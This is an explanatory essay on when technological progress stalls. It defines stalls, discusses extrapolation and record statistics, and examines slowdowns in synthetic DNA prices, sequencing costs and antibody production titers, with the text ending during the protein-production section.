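# Can progress toward a technology stall abruptly? Synthetic DNA, protein production, fusion power and the forecasting of AI and brain technology

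## What counts as a stall, and what counts as abrupt

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, some of them for decades. Solar panels are the standard example. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*), and since 1980 the price has fallen by about 10% a year. Many forecasts about computing, AI and the mapping of brains assume that trends like this will continue. But some technologies improved steadily for decades and then slowed sharply or stopped, and forecasts that extended the old trend were then wrong by a factor that grew every year. How often this happens depends a good deal on how a stall is defined.

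### Measures, trends and doubling times

A measure is a quantity people use to track progress, such as price per gigabyte or grams of protein per litre. It needs a precise definition. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a dataset on computer memory, tracks the cheapest listed retail price per gigabyte in nominal dollars. The average price, or the contract price that large buyers pay, could follow a different curve. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured in lumens per watt for lamps and watt-hours per kilogram for car batteries. Measuring laboratory prototypes instead would have given a different curve.

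A measure changes exponentially when it changes by the same percentage every year. For costs, Farmer and Lafond write this as

$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$$

where $p_0$ is the cost at the start, $p_t$ the cost $t$ years later and $\mu$ the yearly rate, which is negative when the cost falls. Taking logarithms gives $\log p_t = \log p_0 + \mu t$, a straight line with slope $\mu$. A logarithmic scale does the same thing on a chart. Equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential progress shows up as a straight line and a slowdown as a bend. On an ordinary scale a falling price soon hugs the bottom of the chart, where nobody could see a bend.

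The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double, $\ln 2/\mu$. A falling price has a halving time instead, and a price that falls 10% a year halves about every six and a half years. Modest differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. Moore's law, the rule of thumb about the growth of computer chips, is quoted both as a doubling every year and as a doubling every 18 months. Sood and colleagues point out that over ten years the first version implies a gain of more than 1,000 times and the second a gain of 100 times.

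Trend extrapolation means forecasting that a measure will keep changing at its past rate. Farmer and Lafond do this by taking the logarithm of the latest cost and adding the past yearly rate times the number of years ahead. In their model, the logarithm changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the expected error grows with the length of the forecast even if the drift never changes. They tested the method on the histories of 53 technologies, withholding the later data each time, and it worked well enough for them to put odds on future prices. Several of the series contain clear breaks in trend, but Farmer and Lafond think such breaks are not large or common enough to defeat forecasting. That conclusion applies to the group as a whole, and a forecast for a single technology can still fail if its trend breaks.

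The main rival to the exponential is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling:

$$x_t = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the midpoint, when the measure is at half its ceiling. Long before $t_0$ the curve is practically the exponential $L e^{k(t-t_0)}$, so the two are hard to tell apart from early data. The percentage growth rate is $k(1 - x/L)$, so it falls to half its early value when the measure reaches half its ceiling.

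### The definitions

A technology stalls when a named measure of it improves at less than half its earlier rate, on a logarithmic scale, for at least five years. A stall is abrupt if the slowdown happens within two or three years rather than over a decade. A plateau is a stall in which the measure hardly improves.

The price of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell by about 36% a year between 1957 and 2018, but by only 15% a year from 2010, according to *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A tenfold fall takes 5.1 years at the long-run rate and 14 years at the later rate. On a logarithmic scale, the later rate is about 36% of the long-run one, and it lasted for more than five years. DRAM therefore stalled on price per gigabyte, but it did not reach a plateau, because the price kept falling. We would need the yearly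 figures, not just these two averages, to tell whether the stall was abrupt.

Growth that follows a logistic curve usually slows too gradually to count as abrupt under the definition used here. If a measure at first doubles every two years and approaches a ceiling along such a curve, its growth rate takes a little over six years to fall from 90% of its early value to 50%, and over twelve to fall from 90% to 10%. Unless the early growth was very fast, a slowdown within two or three years points to something other than a smooth approach to a limit.

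The thresholds are conventions. If the cut-off had been a quarter of the earlier rate, DRAM would not have counted as stalled. Demographers have had the same problem with countries where birth rates stopped falling. *Slowdowns of fertility decline* (Grimm, Günther and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers disagree on how many years of slow decline make a stall and on whether a slowdown counts at all. *Stalls in fertility decline are not that easy to detect*, an article in the population research magazine N-IUSSP, compares three published definitions: fertility stops falling, it falls by less than 0.05 children per woman a year, or its decline slows by a statistically significant amount. Only 10 of 56 countries show a stall under all three. Grimm and colleagues also found that only about a third of the countries that two earlier studies had classed as stalled would still count as stalled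 ten years later.

They also distinguish high fertility in a country that has stayed poor from high fertility despite rising incomes and schooling. Similarly, progress in a technology may slow because money and labour went elsewhere, or it may slow even though they kept coming. The definition of a stall covers both cases, so a stall alone is not evidence of a physical limit.

### An invented price

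Suppose a product's price has halved every two years for decades. One day, when the price is $100, the halving time changes to ten years and stays there. A forecaster who does not know this extends the old trend.

| Years after the change | Price by extrapolation | True price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50.00 | $87 | 1.7-fold |
| 5 | $17.70 | $71 | 4-fold |
| 10 | $3.13 | $50 | 16-fold |
| 20 | $0.10 | $25 | 256-fold |

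At the old pace, the price would halve five times in ten years, falling to 1/32 of its starting value. At the new pace it halves once, to 1/2, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of sixteen even though the product kept getting cheaper. The number of halvings per year fell suddenly and permanently to a fifth of its old value, which makes this an abrupt stall but not a plateau.

Much of the forecast's error comes from how abruptly the rate changed. If the rate had instead moved steadily from the old value to the new one over the ten years, the price would have halved three times, to $12.50, and the forecast would have been off by a factor of four.

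The loss can also be measured in years of delay. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which looked for sudden leaps in technology, measures each leap by how many years of progress at the past rate it delivered at once. Its cut-offs of 10 years for a moderate leap and 100 for a large one are conventions too. The same method can be used to measure a stall. The invented product took ten years to reach a price of $50 and would have taken two on the old trend, so it is eight years behind schedule.

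### Four situations that people call a stall

In the clearest case, the measure itself stops improving. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) gives the example of farm tractors, whose average fuel efficiency stopped improving around 1940. The definition describes this case, but the other three can look the same on a chart or in a headline.

A price can stall while the technique behind it keeps improving, because prices reflect profit margins and scarcity as well as production costs. For example, TechSpot, a technology news site, cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that memory prices have risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024, and attributes the rise largely to demand from the AI sector. Someone tracking price per gigabyte would record a steep reversal, but a shortage does not reduce engineers' ability to build dense chips. Buyers of synthetic DNA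 likewise see a price per base and not the maker's costs, so a stall in that price would not by itself show that the technique had stalled.

A goal can stay out of reach while the measure of progress toward it improves fast. The triple product of fusion plasmas (density times temperature times how long the plasma holds its energy) climbed steeply until the 1990s, but no power plant ran on fusion during that time. A working plant requires reaching a threshold, and getting halfway there provides no electricity. The complaint that "fusion never gets anywhere" can therefore be fair about the goal even in years when it is false about the measure.

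The last possibility is that results are near the top of the scale used to measure them. If a class sits the same exam every year and the best pupils already score 98 out of 100, their marks will level off however much more they learn. The warning sign is that results bunch just below the maximum score. Counting errors instead of marks helps for a while, because going from 98 to 99 marks halves the number of errors, but once the pupils make none, only a harder exam can show whether they are still improving.

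### Why records move in steps

Much of the long-run data on technology consists of records, such as the tallest structure or the fastest car. A record can only rise or stay where it is, so its chart looks like a staircase even when the people working on the technology make steady progress.

The best product on sale behaves in much the same way. Sood and colleagues followed 25 technologies and found flat years followed by jumps, so they proposed a model of steps and waits. Limits on production, agreements between competitors and regulation can all keep the best available product from improving for years. In their model, the average wait is 19.73 years for incandescent lamps, 3.63 for LEDs and 1.25 for magnetic storage. Five flat years are therefore normal for incandescent lamps but four times the average wait for magnetic storage. When they tested forecasts on the most recent five years, assuming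 no change did better than fitting an exponential, with a median error of 0.24 against 0.45 on a logarithmic scale when neither had extra explanatory variables. This doesn't show that progress had ended, because a single wait often lasts five years or more.

Suppose a series of attempts differ only by luck, with no underlying improvement. The $n$th attempt is equally likely to hold any rank among the first $n$, so it sets a record with probability $1/n$, as Krug explains in *Records in a changing world*. On average, a hundred attempts yield about five records, half of them within the first seven attempts. On a chart, this looks like a burst of progress followed by a stall, even though there was no underlying improvement at any point.

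Now add steady improvement. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, study results of the form

$$X_n = Y_n + cn$$

where $Y_n$ is the luck of year $n$ and $c$ is the amount by which the underlying level rises each year. If $X_n$ is the logarithm of a measure, a constant $c$ is plain exponential progress. For one convenient distribution of luck, the Gumbel distribution with its scale set to one, the chance of a record in any year settles at $1 - e^{-c}$, independently of what happened in other years. The chance of $k$ years in a row without a record is then $e^{-ck}$.

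With $c = 0.5$, a new record comes in 39% of years. Each record has an 8% chance of standing for at least five more years, and a fifty-year series will contain between one and two such stretches on average. With $c = 0.25$, the chance rises to 29% and the average to about three. Every one of these flat stretches meets the five-year test for a stall, even though the underlying rate never changed. But at $c = 0.5$ the probability of a twenty-year gap is $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000, so a change in the underlying process becomes a much better explanation.

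These figures hold only if luck follows a Gumbel distribution. For other distributions, Franke and colleagues found that records are not independent and that one record tends to make another soon after it less likely, so the exact odds differ. The odds also depend on the number of attempts. In a model of athletics that Krug describes, records keep falling at a constant rate because the pool of competitors grows exponentially, even though nobody's ability improves. Conversely, an abandoned technology's record will stand for a long time because few people are trying to break it. Anyone judging whether a flat record marks a real stall should compare the gap with earlier gaps in the same series and, where the data exist, look at all the attempts, not only those that set records.

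## Synthetic DNA: how the fall in price slowed

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA can send its sequence to a supplier, who builds the molecule chemically. In 2008 the price of a made-to-order gene had been halving about every year and a half. If that trend had continued, genes would have cost less than a hundredth of a cent per base in 2026. The cheapest advertised genes that year cost several hundred times as much. The fall in the price of the short strands used to build genes also slowed, but in a different way.

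### One base at a time

DNA is a chain of units called bases, which come in four kinds. *Synthetic DNA Synthesis and Assembly* (Hughes and Ellington, 2017) describes phosphoramidite chemistry, the method commercial suppliers have relied on since the 1980s. The method adds one base per cycle to chains anchored on a solid support. First, acid removes a protecting group from the free end of each chain. The next base then joins that end, and its own protecting group stops any more from joining in that cycle. A capping step blocks the chains that failed to take up the base, so that they stay short rather than continue to grow with a base missing. Finally, iodine stabilises the new link.

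Some chains fail in every cycle, and the failures compound. If a fraction $p$ of the chains succeeds each time, the fraction still complete after $n$ cycles is

$$p^n$$

If each base is added successfully 99.5% of the time, about 37% of 200-base strands are complete ($0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$). At 99%, only 13% would be. *Engineering DNA*, a 2019 roadmap from the US research consortium EBRC, puts the yield per cycle at about 99.5% even after a great deal of optimisation. At that rate, fewer than 1% of 1,000-base strands would be complete. Raising that share to 37% would require a success rate of 99.9%, or a fifth as many failures per cycle.

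Genes are often a thousand base pairs or longer, so suppliers assemble them from oligos, which are short single strands of up to about 100 bases (200 with some methods). Neighbouring oligos have overlapping sequences that stick together, and enzymes join and copy them. Failures compound here too. EBRC estimates that an assembly of ten pieces with a 90% success rate at each junction is correct 35% of the time, so the maker has to sequence about seven copies to be 95% sure of finding a correct one.

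### The price of oligos

Rob Carlson, a biotechnology analyst and investor, began collecting DNA prices in 2000, mostly by phoning people in the industry and searching journals and technical notes. These are some of his figures, in dollars per base. The oligos are made in columns, small tubes that each produce one sequence at a time.

| Year | Column-made oligo | Gene |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.75 | – |
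| 1999 | – | 25 |
| 2000 | 0.30 | – |
| 2003 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 2006 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2007 | – | 0.50 |
| 2009 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 2012 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 2014 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2016 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2017 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The price of oligos fell from $0.75 a base in 1995 to $0.10 in 2006, about 17% a year, and then to $0.05 in 2017, about 6% a year. On a logarithmic scale the later rate is 34% of the earlier one, so column-made oligos stalled on price per base, though they did not reach a plateau. Allowing for inflation of 2% a year throughout raises the ratio only to about 41%. Had the 1995–2006 trend continued, the price in 2017 would have been about $0.013, roughly a quarter of the price Carlson found.

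The price fell by about 21% a year between 2000 and 2003, 13% over the next three years, 7% from 2006 to 2009, 9% from 2009 to 2012 and 4% after that. This looks like a gradual slowdown over six years or more, but Carlson's table can't rule out a sharp bend around 2005, because it has only one price every three years for the critical period and rounds to the nearest cent. A price that fell 17% a year until 2005 and 6% a year from then on would be within a cent of every entry from 2003 to 2017.

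### The price of genes

The fall in gene prices slowed much more suddenly. Genes went from $25 a base in 1999 to $0.50 in 2007, a fall of 39% a year. Carlson (2008) found in *DNA Synthesis "Learning Curve"* that the cost of assembly (the gene price minus the oligo price) had been halving about every 18 months. That trend was already ending when he wrote. The gene price had halved between 2006 and 2007, but it fell only 22% over the next two years. From 2007 to 2014 it fell by about 16% a year, 35% of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. This abrupt stall lasted seven years. Halving every 18 months would have brought the price down to two cents a base by 2014, but it was still fifteen cents.

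In February 2014, Carlson wrote in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* that prices "have stopped falling precipitously", and advised readers to refer anyone who claimed otherwise to the data. The gene price in his own data then fell more than sevenfold in three years, to two cents in 2017. He still did not expect such a fall in March 2016, when he put the decline at about 5% a year in *On DNA and Transistors*. A month later Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA on silicon chips, launched its first genes.

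The two-cent figure is hard to match with any published price. Genes have two strands, so suppliers charge per base pair, and in 2016 Carlson halved one such quote to get a price per base. Hughes and Ellington reported 10 to 30 cents per base pair in 2017, which is 5 to 15 cents per base by Carlson's method. According to Instrument Business Outlook's *Twist Bioscience to Go Public*, Twist charged 9 cents per base pair in 2018, or 4.5 cents per base.

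A bulk discount might explain the gap. Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers microbes for other companies, spent $4.3 million with Twist in the 2017 financial year and had a contract for up to 100 million base pairs, according to Twist Bioscience's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2018). If Ginkgo received all of them that year, which is a guess, it paid about four cents per base pair, or two per base. Carlson's last entries would then track what the biggest customer paid. At Twist's list price, genes became about 26% cheaper each year from 2014 to 2018, which is still an acceleration but a much smaller one than his table implies.

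Since then the fall in list prices has stalled again, and this time prices have hardly moved, at least before adjusting for inflation. In July 2026 Twist Bioscience's *Gene Synthesis*, its product page, listed unverified gene fragments from 7 cents per base pair and clonal genes, which come from a single verified copy, from 9 cents. If the 2018 product matches the clonal genes, the price has stayed the same; if it matches the fragments, the price has fallen by about 3% a year. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* (2026), from a site that compares suppliers, listed four advertised prices in August 2026, ranging from 7 to 15 cents.

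Buyers now get more for their money. In 2016 Carlson was hearing of delivery times of weeks or months, while Twist now advertises fragments in as little as two days and clonal genes in four. BriefGlance's *Elegen Slashes DNA Synthesis Costs, Igniting a Biotech Arms Race* (2026) reports that Elegen, a competitor, cut its price in January 2026 to 7 cents per base pair for DNA up to 15,000 base pairs long, with as little as one error in 70,000 base pairs. These are the companies' own claims, but if they are roughly right, length, accuracy and speed kept improving while the lowest price per base pair stayed the same.

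### The chemistry and its alternatives

Carlson (2018), in *Competition and the Future of Reading and Writing DNA*, attributes the slowdown partly to the chemistry, which is decades old and in his view has reached technical and therefore economic limits. The yield arithmetic supports a limit on length, but it is much weaker evidence for a limit on price, because the same basic chemistry makes far cheaper DNA on arrays.

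An array is a chip with tens of thousands of spots or more, each growing a different oligo. Depending on the design, light, electric charge or an inkjet printer controls which base joins at which spot. The quantities are a hundred to ten thousand times smaller than in a column, so each sequence needs far less of the expensive chemicals. Hughes and Ellington put the cost of array-made oligos at $0.00001 to $0.0001 a base, against $0.05 to $0.10 for columns. Twist claims that its chips use a millionth as much of the most expensive reagent as older methods.

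Array oligos can't always replace column-made ones, however. They come off the chip as a mixed pool, in tiny amounts and usually with more errors, so a laboratory that wants a single sequence will probably still buy column-made oligos. Gene makers can work with pools, which is probably how genes came to cost less per base than column-made oligos in Carlson's table by 2016, since no supplier could build a gene for three cents a base from oligos that cost five.

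It is unclear how array prices have changed since then. In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), Carlson gives an "asserted" range of $0.00001 to $0.001 a base, the same range the geneticists Kosuri and Church published in 2014. Production volumes are also uncertain. In *Guesstimating the Size of the Global Array Synthesis Market*, Carlson estimated that in 2017 the world made about 5 trillion bases a year on arrays and about 30 billion on columns. But he also relays a report that one manufacturer, Agilent, ships more than 30 billion bases a day, which would come to about 11 trillion a year.

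Cheaper oligos would no longer lower the price of genes much. At $0.001 a base, the two bases in each base pair cost $0.002, about 3% of the price of a gene sold at $0.07 per base pair. Overlaps and spare copies raise that share somewhat, but most of the price must come from assembly, error removal, checking, overheads and any profit.

The main alternative to phosphoramidite chemistry is enzymatic synthesis, in which an enzyme adds the bases. Its developers hope to make longer strands than phosphoramidite chemistry allows. Carlson saw no new chemistry close to market in 2014, and EBRC still treated enzymatic synthesis as a developing technology in 2019. *Gene Synthesis Service Market*, a consultancy forecast with figures for 2025, lists it as a commercial platform alongside arrays. It therefore seems to have reached the market, but the lowest advertised price in 2026 is still about what Twist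 charged in 2018.

### Labour and other fixed costs

The cost of running the business, rather than the chemistry, may set the price of column-made oligos. In his 2014 post Carlson reported that the cost of an ordinary oligo, up to about 50 bases, no longer depended on its length in most cases, because rent, insurance and labour outweighed materials. The price per base is then a fixed price per tube divided by the number of bases. Hughes and Ellington disagree, at least about genes, and call the reagents for making oligos the major cost. Arrays don't settle the question, because they spread both labour and reagents over thousands of sequences.

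A fixed cost can produce a stall without any slowdown in the underlying technique. Suppose the price per base has a constant part $F$ and a variable part that shrinks exponentially:

$$p_t = F + V e^{-kt}$$

With $F$ at 4.5 cents and a variable part that starts at 70.5 cents in 1995 and falls by about 20% a year, this curve passes within about two cents of every oligo price in Carlson's table, and within a cent from 2006 on. The variable part keeps falling at the same rate, but the total price falls more slowly because the fixed part's share of it grows from 6% in 1995 to almost 90% in 2017. The fit does not prove that this happened, since a sharp bend in 2005 fits about as well. The two explanations have different implications for future prices. If fixed costs caused the slowdown, column-made oligos will stay near five cents until someone automates the labour, and better chemistry alone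 would hardly lower the price.

Carlson expected little further improvement unless someone replaced the human labour or found a new chemistry. The fixed-cost explanation works less well for genes. In 2007, when the fall in gene prices slowed, a gene still cost at least five times as much per base as its oligos, so assembly could still have become much cheaper.

### A market that needs few copies

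Carlson's explanation is mainly economic. By his estimate, the whole gene synthesis industry took in about $150 million in 2015, no more than it had a decade earlier and possibly less. If the price drops tenfold, suppliers have to sell ten times as many bases to keep the same revenue. Intel managed this with transistors because each new device needed more of them than the last, but no product creates similar growth in demand for synthetic DNA. A company may test many versions of a gene, but once it has chosen one and put it into a microbe, the microbe copies the DNA every time it divides, so the company doesn't need to buy more.

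Cheaper DNA doesn't make the whole project much cheaper either. In one of Carlson's examples, a company spends $50 million developing a product, including $50,000 on DNA. Cutting the DNA bill to $500 would reduce the total by about 0.1 per cent.

Ginkgo is a good test of this argument, because Twist believed it was the largest buyer of synthetic DNA in the world. Its first big order, for 100 million base pairs, equalled a tenth of the world market in 2015, according to Twist Bioscience's *Ginkgo Bioworks To Purchase 100 Million Base Pairs Of Synthetic DNA* (2015). Business Wire reported that Ginkgo had bought about a billion base pairs in the four years to April 2022. But its spending did not keep growing. Ginkgo paid Twist $5.5 million in the nine months to June 2018, and in May 2025 the two companies renegotiated their contract to $15 million over three years, according to GuruFocus' *Twist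 Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks Revise Collaboration* (2025). That is $5 million a year, less than Ginkgo was paying in 2018. One customer may have had its own reasons, but this is what one would expect if Carlson is right.

A small market also makes it hard to recover the cost of a new technique. At least three companies that tried to build genes from array oligos, Codon Devices, Gen9 and Cambrian Genomics, went bankrupt or were acquired. Twist lost $59.3 million in the 2017 financial year on revenue of $10.8 million. Carlson says the price of synthetic DNA has often been below the cost of making it. Investors may therefore have paid for part of the price cut after 2014, and the cost of making genes may have fallen less than the price.

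A small market can't have set off the stall in 2007, because the price of genes fell fiftyfold between 1999 and 2007, when the market was no bigger. Market size better explains why nobody hurried to end the stall. Even that explanation would be weaker for recent years if the consultancy forecast is right that gene synthesis services were worth $1.67 billion in 2025. The market would then have reached eleven times Carlson's figure for 2015, while list prices stayed flat for most of the period. But the two estimates probably don't cover the same things, and Carlson thinks most market reports of this kind describe their methods poorly.

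Data storage is the product most likely to change the economics, since every file written in DNA needs new bases. Carlson estimates that a DNA drive would have to write about two billion bases a second to compete with a tape drive. At that speed, a single drive would write as many bases in about 42 minutes as he estimates the world's arrays produce in a year.

Weak demand also made it hard to sell synthesis machines, which cut short another measure of progress, the number of bases one person can make in a day. With commercial machines, this number rose from about 15,000 in 1997 to 2.5 million in 2007, doubling roughly every 16 months. Carlson's series ends there for lack of data. Suppliers kept improving their private machines, which Carlson says must have become much more productive, but they don't publish the figures. He is inconsistent about when new commercial machines stopped appearing.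 His 2018 chapter and his 2025 update say that no new instruments have come out since about 2008, while the post with his price table says that nobody sold new ones for a decade after 2011. Both could be true if the last new model appeared in 2008 and stayed on sale for three years.

### Reading DNA

The price of DNA sequencing (reading DNA instead of writing it) followed a very different course. In Carlson's table it fell 39% a year from 1990 to 2004, from $25 a base to $0.025, and then 70% a year to $0.0000016 in 2012. It stayed there until 2014.

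Carlson attributes both the burst and the pause to changes in competition. Until 2006 one company, Applied Biosystems, dominated the market with a single technique. Then several companies arrived with rival techniques, and prices plunged. By 2014 one of them, Illumina, supplied so much of the market that it effectively set the price and had little reason to cut it. By contrast, companies that sold synthetic DNA competed with one another, but nearly all used the same chemistry.

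The timing fits Carlson's explanation, but the comparison can't separate the effect of competition from other causes. New competitors and much better machines arrived together, and demand for sequencing boomed while demand for synthesis did not. The pause was also too short to count as a stall. After 2014, the price of synthetic genes fell quickly when a company with a different production method entered the market, which gives Carlson's explanation some further support.

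Carlson's sequencing prices for 2015 to 2017 are almost certainly wrong. His table gives $0.0000000016 per base, a thousandth of the 2014 price. He took the last price in his 2014 post from the US National Institutes of Health, whose genome institute, NHGRI, tracks sequencing costs. That price works out at about $4,800 for the three billion bases of a human genome. At the later price, a genome would cost about $5. In March 2016, Carlson plotted a price of $1,000 per genome, about 200 times the price in his table for that year.

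He might have switched from the price of a finished genome to the price of raw data, which is lower because a laboratory has to read each base many times to get a reliable result. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* assumes 30 readings for Illumina machines, so the switch would account for a factor of 30, not 1,000. His figure of $1.60 per billion bases is too low even for raw data, since mathurind's *Sequencing Costs* (2025) gives $3 as the price most state-of-the-art machines could achieve in August 2025. Planetary Technologies' *Bioeconomy Dashboard* (2023), which carries Carlson's charts, mentions an error in the sequencing price in a version from January 2018, and the table may still contain that error.

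At $3 per billion bases, reading a human genome 30 times costs about $270, before the work of preparing the sample. The cost has fallen by about 23% a year from $4,800 in 2014, or somewhat less if preparation and labour are included, as they are in NHGRI's figures. On a logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of the pace of 2004–2012 and roughly half the pace of 1990–2004. Progress in sequencing after 2014 therefore counts as a stall compared with 2004–2012, its best years, but is a borderline case compared with 1990–2004.

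## Protein production: rising yields that levelled off

For a company that makes protein drugs in living cells, production costs depend far more on how much protein the cells make than on the price of synthetic DNA. The usual measure is the titer, the grams of protein per litre of cell culture at harvest. For antibodies, the largest class of protein drugs, the best titers rose about a hundredfold between 1986 and 2004. As far as published figures show, they have only a little more than doubled since then, and many factories get much lower titers.

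### Making antibodies in hamster cells

Most protein drugs come from Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cells, which grow suspended in liquid and can fold large, complicated proteins. As of 2021, CHO cells produced 60% of all approved drugs made with an inserted gene, according to Schulz, Munro and colleagues (2026) in *Systematic review and data-driven insights into CHO cell engineering*. Developers insert the drug's gene together with a second gene that the cells need to survive in a particular medium. They then add a chemical that blocks the second gene's product, so cells with many copies of both genes are more likely to survive. The genes usually land at a random place in the cell's DNA, and output depends heavily on that location. Developers therefore screen hundreds or thousands of cell lines, according to BioPharm International's *Recombinant Protein Production Yields from Mammalian Cells*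 (2008).

Manufacturers freeze the chosen cell line in vials of about a million cells. In *Advances in recombinant antibody manufacturing*, Kunert and Reinhart (2016) estimate that growing enough cells to fill a 20,000-litre tank takes about 29 days and yields two tons of cells. In the standard method, fed-batch culture, operators add nutrients at intervals for one or two weeks and then harvest the liquid, into which the cells have secreted the protein.

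Three factors determine the titer:

$$\text{titer} \approx N \times t \times q$$

Here $N$ is the average number of living cells per litre, $t$ the number of days and $q$ the protein each cell makes per day, in picograms (trillionths of a gram). Suppose a culture averages 10 million living cells per millilitre, or $10^{10}$ per litre, and each cell makes 20 picograms a day. Each litre then gains 0.2 grams of protein a day and contains 2.8 grams after 14 days. Doubling any one factor doubles the titer if the other two stay the same, though they often change.

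### From 50 milligrams to more than 10 grams

In 1986 a standard CHO process ran for up to seven days and yielded 50 milligrams per litre, with each cell making 10 picograms a day. By 2004 the highest reported figures were 5 grams per litre and 90 picograms per cell per day, in cultures lasting up to three weeks. Titer therefore grew 29% a year, although this compares a standard process with a record one. *Industrialization of mAb production technology* (Kelley, 2009) notes that some companies were already reporting 10 to 13 grams per litre, so titer still grew around 20% a year after 2004.

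Published titers have hardly risen since 2009. Schulz and colleagues still say industrial antibody production can exceed 10 grams per litre. Companies keep their titers secret, so the true record is probably higher. But if titers had kept growing at even half the old rate, the 13 grams per litre reached in 2009 would have become about 115 by 2026, and companies are unlikely to have hidden a gap that large. The best fed-batch titer has therefore almost certainly stalled, and may be close to a plateau. Kunert and Reinhart list a culture of human cells that reached 27 grams per litre, but its operators concentrated the product by keeping it in the tank while fresh medium flowed through.

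The published figures are too sparse to show whether the slowdown took two years or ten. According to Schulz and colleagues, *The emerging role of systems biology for engineering protein production* (Kuo, Chiang and colleagues, 2017) found that titer improvements levelled off around 2007. Its data came from 74 papers. The titers Kelley reported suggest a slightly later date for the best industrial processes.

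The average for products on the market is much lower. In a 2015 survey in the trade magazine BioProcess International, two industry consultants put it at no more than 0.2 to 0.5 grams per litre in the 1980s and early 1990s and 2.56 in 2014. They describe the growth as a fairly steady 20% or so a year from the early 1990s, but this can't be right, because their own figures imply roughly 8% to 12%. At 20% a year, an average of 0.2 grams in 1992 would have reached 11 grams by 2014.

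The consultants expected yields of about 3.25 grams per litre in 2019 and less than 3.5 until 2029. That would be growth of at most about 2% a year from 2014 to 2029, slow enough to count as a stall, but it was only a forecast. New processes already exceeded the average. *Evolving trends in mAb production processes* (Shukla, Wolfe and colleagues, 2017) reported that antibody cultures routinely passed 5 grams per litre in 14 days. *Increased MSX level improves biological productivity and production stability* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2020) reported that a number of manufacturing processes yielded at most about 5 grams per litre, even though more than 10 had become attainable.

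### More cells, but little more from each cell

The formula for titer can be turned round to estimate the average cell density of past cultures.

| Culture | Titer (g/L) | Days | Picograms per cell per day | Implied density (million cells/mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard process, 1986 | 0.05 | 7 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Highest reported, 2004 | 5 | 21 | 90 | 2.6 |
| Fed-batch culture listed by Kunert and Reinhart | 13 | 18 | 49 | 15 |

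The second row assumes that the records for titer and for output per cell came from the same culture, which may not be true. If they did, output per cell rose ninefold between 1986 and 2004, while density and duration each rose three- or fourfold. The 13-gram culture reached its titer with barely half the output per cell of the 2004 record, because it had nearly six times as many cells.

These are only individual cultures, but Yao, Aron and colleagues at Bristol Myers Squibb and Tufts University describe the same shift across the industry in *A Metabolomics Approach to Increasing Chinese Hamster Ovary (CHO) Cell Productivity* (2021). They attribute much of the recent rise in titers to denser cultures that stay alive longer, and say output per cell has improved only to a limited extent. Production cultures reached about 2 million cells per millilitre in the 1980s, while the first 12 cell lines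 in the study peaked at between 18 and 39 million. The researchers expect cell density to approach its upper limit soon, at least in processes that continually replace the medium.

Cell density also trades off against output per cell. Among those 12 lines, the ones that grew densest tended to make less protein per cell, and the line that grew most had the lowest titer. When Yao and colleagues added citrate to the medium of six lines in small bioreactors, output per cell rose in five of them, but peak density fell by 10% to 35%. Titers still rose in four lines, by 15% to 107%.

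In an extreme case among the experiments that Schulz and colleagues collected, one team raised output per cell ninefold, from 20 to 180 picograms a day, by making the cells overproduce a regulatory protein and adding sodium butyrate. The titer only doubled, from 4.8 to 9.8 grams per litre. If the output figures are averages over the whole culture, cell density multiplied by days in culture must have fallen by more than three quarters.

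### Fourteen years of genetic engineering

Schulz and colleagues reviewed 164 papers, published from 2011 to 2024, that reported how altering the genes or RNA of CHO cells affected titer or output per cell. The median of the best improvements reported in each paper was 2.1-fold. Across periods of two or three years, the median stayed between 1.8 and 2.5, with a slight downward drift that was not statistically significant. The CHO genome had become available in 2011 and the gene-editing tool CRISPR soon afterwards, so one might have expected the improvements to get bigger.

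If every team had started from the previous team's best cells, a constant 2.1-fold gain per paper would have produced exponential growth. But more than half of the papers started with poor producers, cells that made less than a gram per litre or less than 10 picograms per cell per day, and only a fifth started with good ones. The gains therefore mostly repeat the same early step instead of building on each other. The median gain was 2.5-fold for poor producers and 1.8-fold for good ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

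The review also leaves out work on media and culture conditions, which Schulz and colleagues call major drivers of past gains. Laboratory results may also take some time to reach factories. Most CRISPR patents will not expire before 2032, and drug companies mainly use the tool for exploratory research, not in the cells that make their products.

### Folding, purification and regulation

One possible limit on yields is how fast the cell can process antibodies. An antibody consists of four chains, which the cell has to fold, join and pass through a series of internal compartments before secreting them. If the cell makes chains faster than it can process them, misfolded protein builds up and the stress can kill the cell. Kunert and Reinhart describe an experiment in which extra copies of a protein that guides new chains into the first compartment raised the output of difficult-to-make antibodies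 several-fold.

This is good evidence of a bottleneck for difficult antibodies, but much weaker evidence of a general ceiling. In the review by Schulz and colleagues, changes aimed at folding, processing and secretion brought the smallest median gain of any group, 1.3-fold. They should have helped more if secretion were the only bottleneck. Several steps may limit output at once, which would also explain why changing several genes together worked somewhat better than changing one. Cultures also have physical room for more cells. At the highest densities reported in 2008, 10 to 15 million per millilitre, cells took up less than 5% of the culture's volume.

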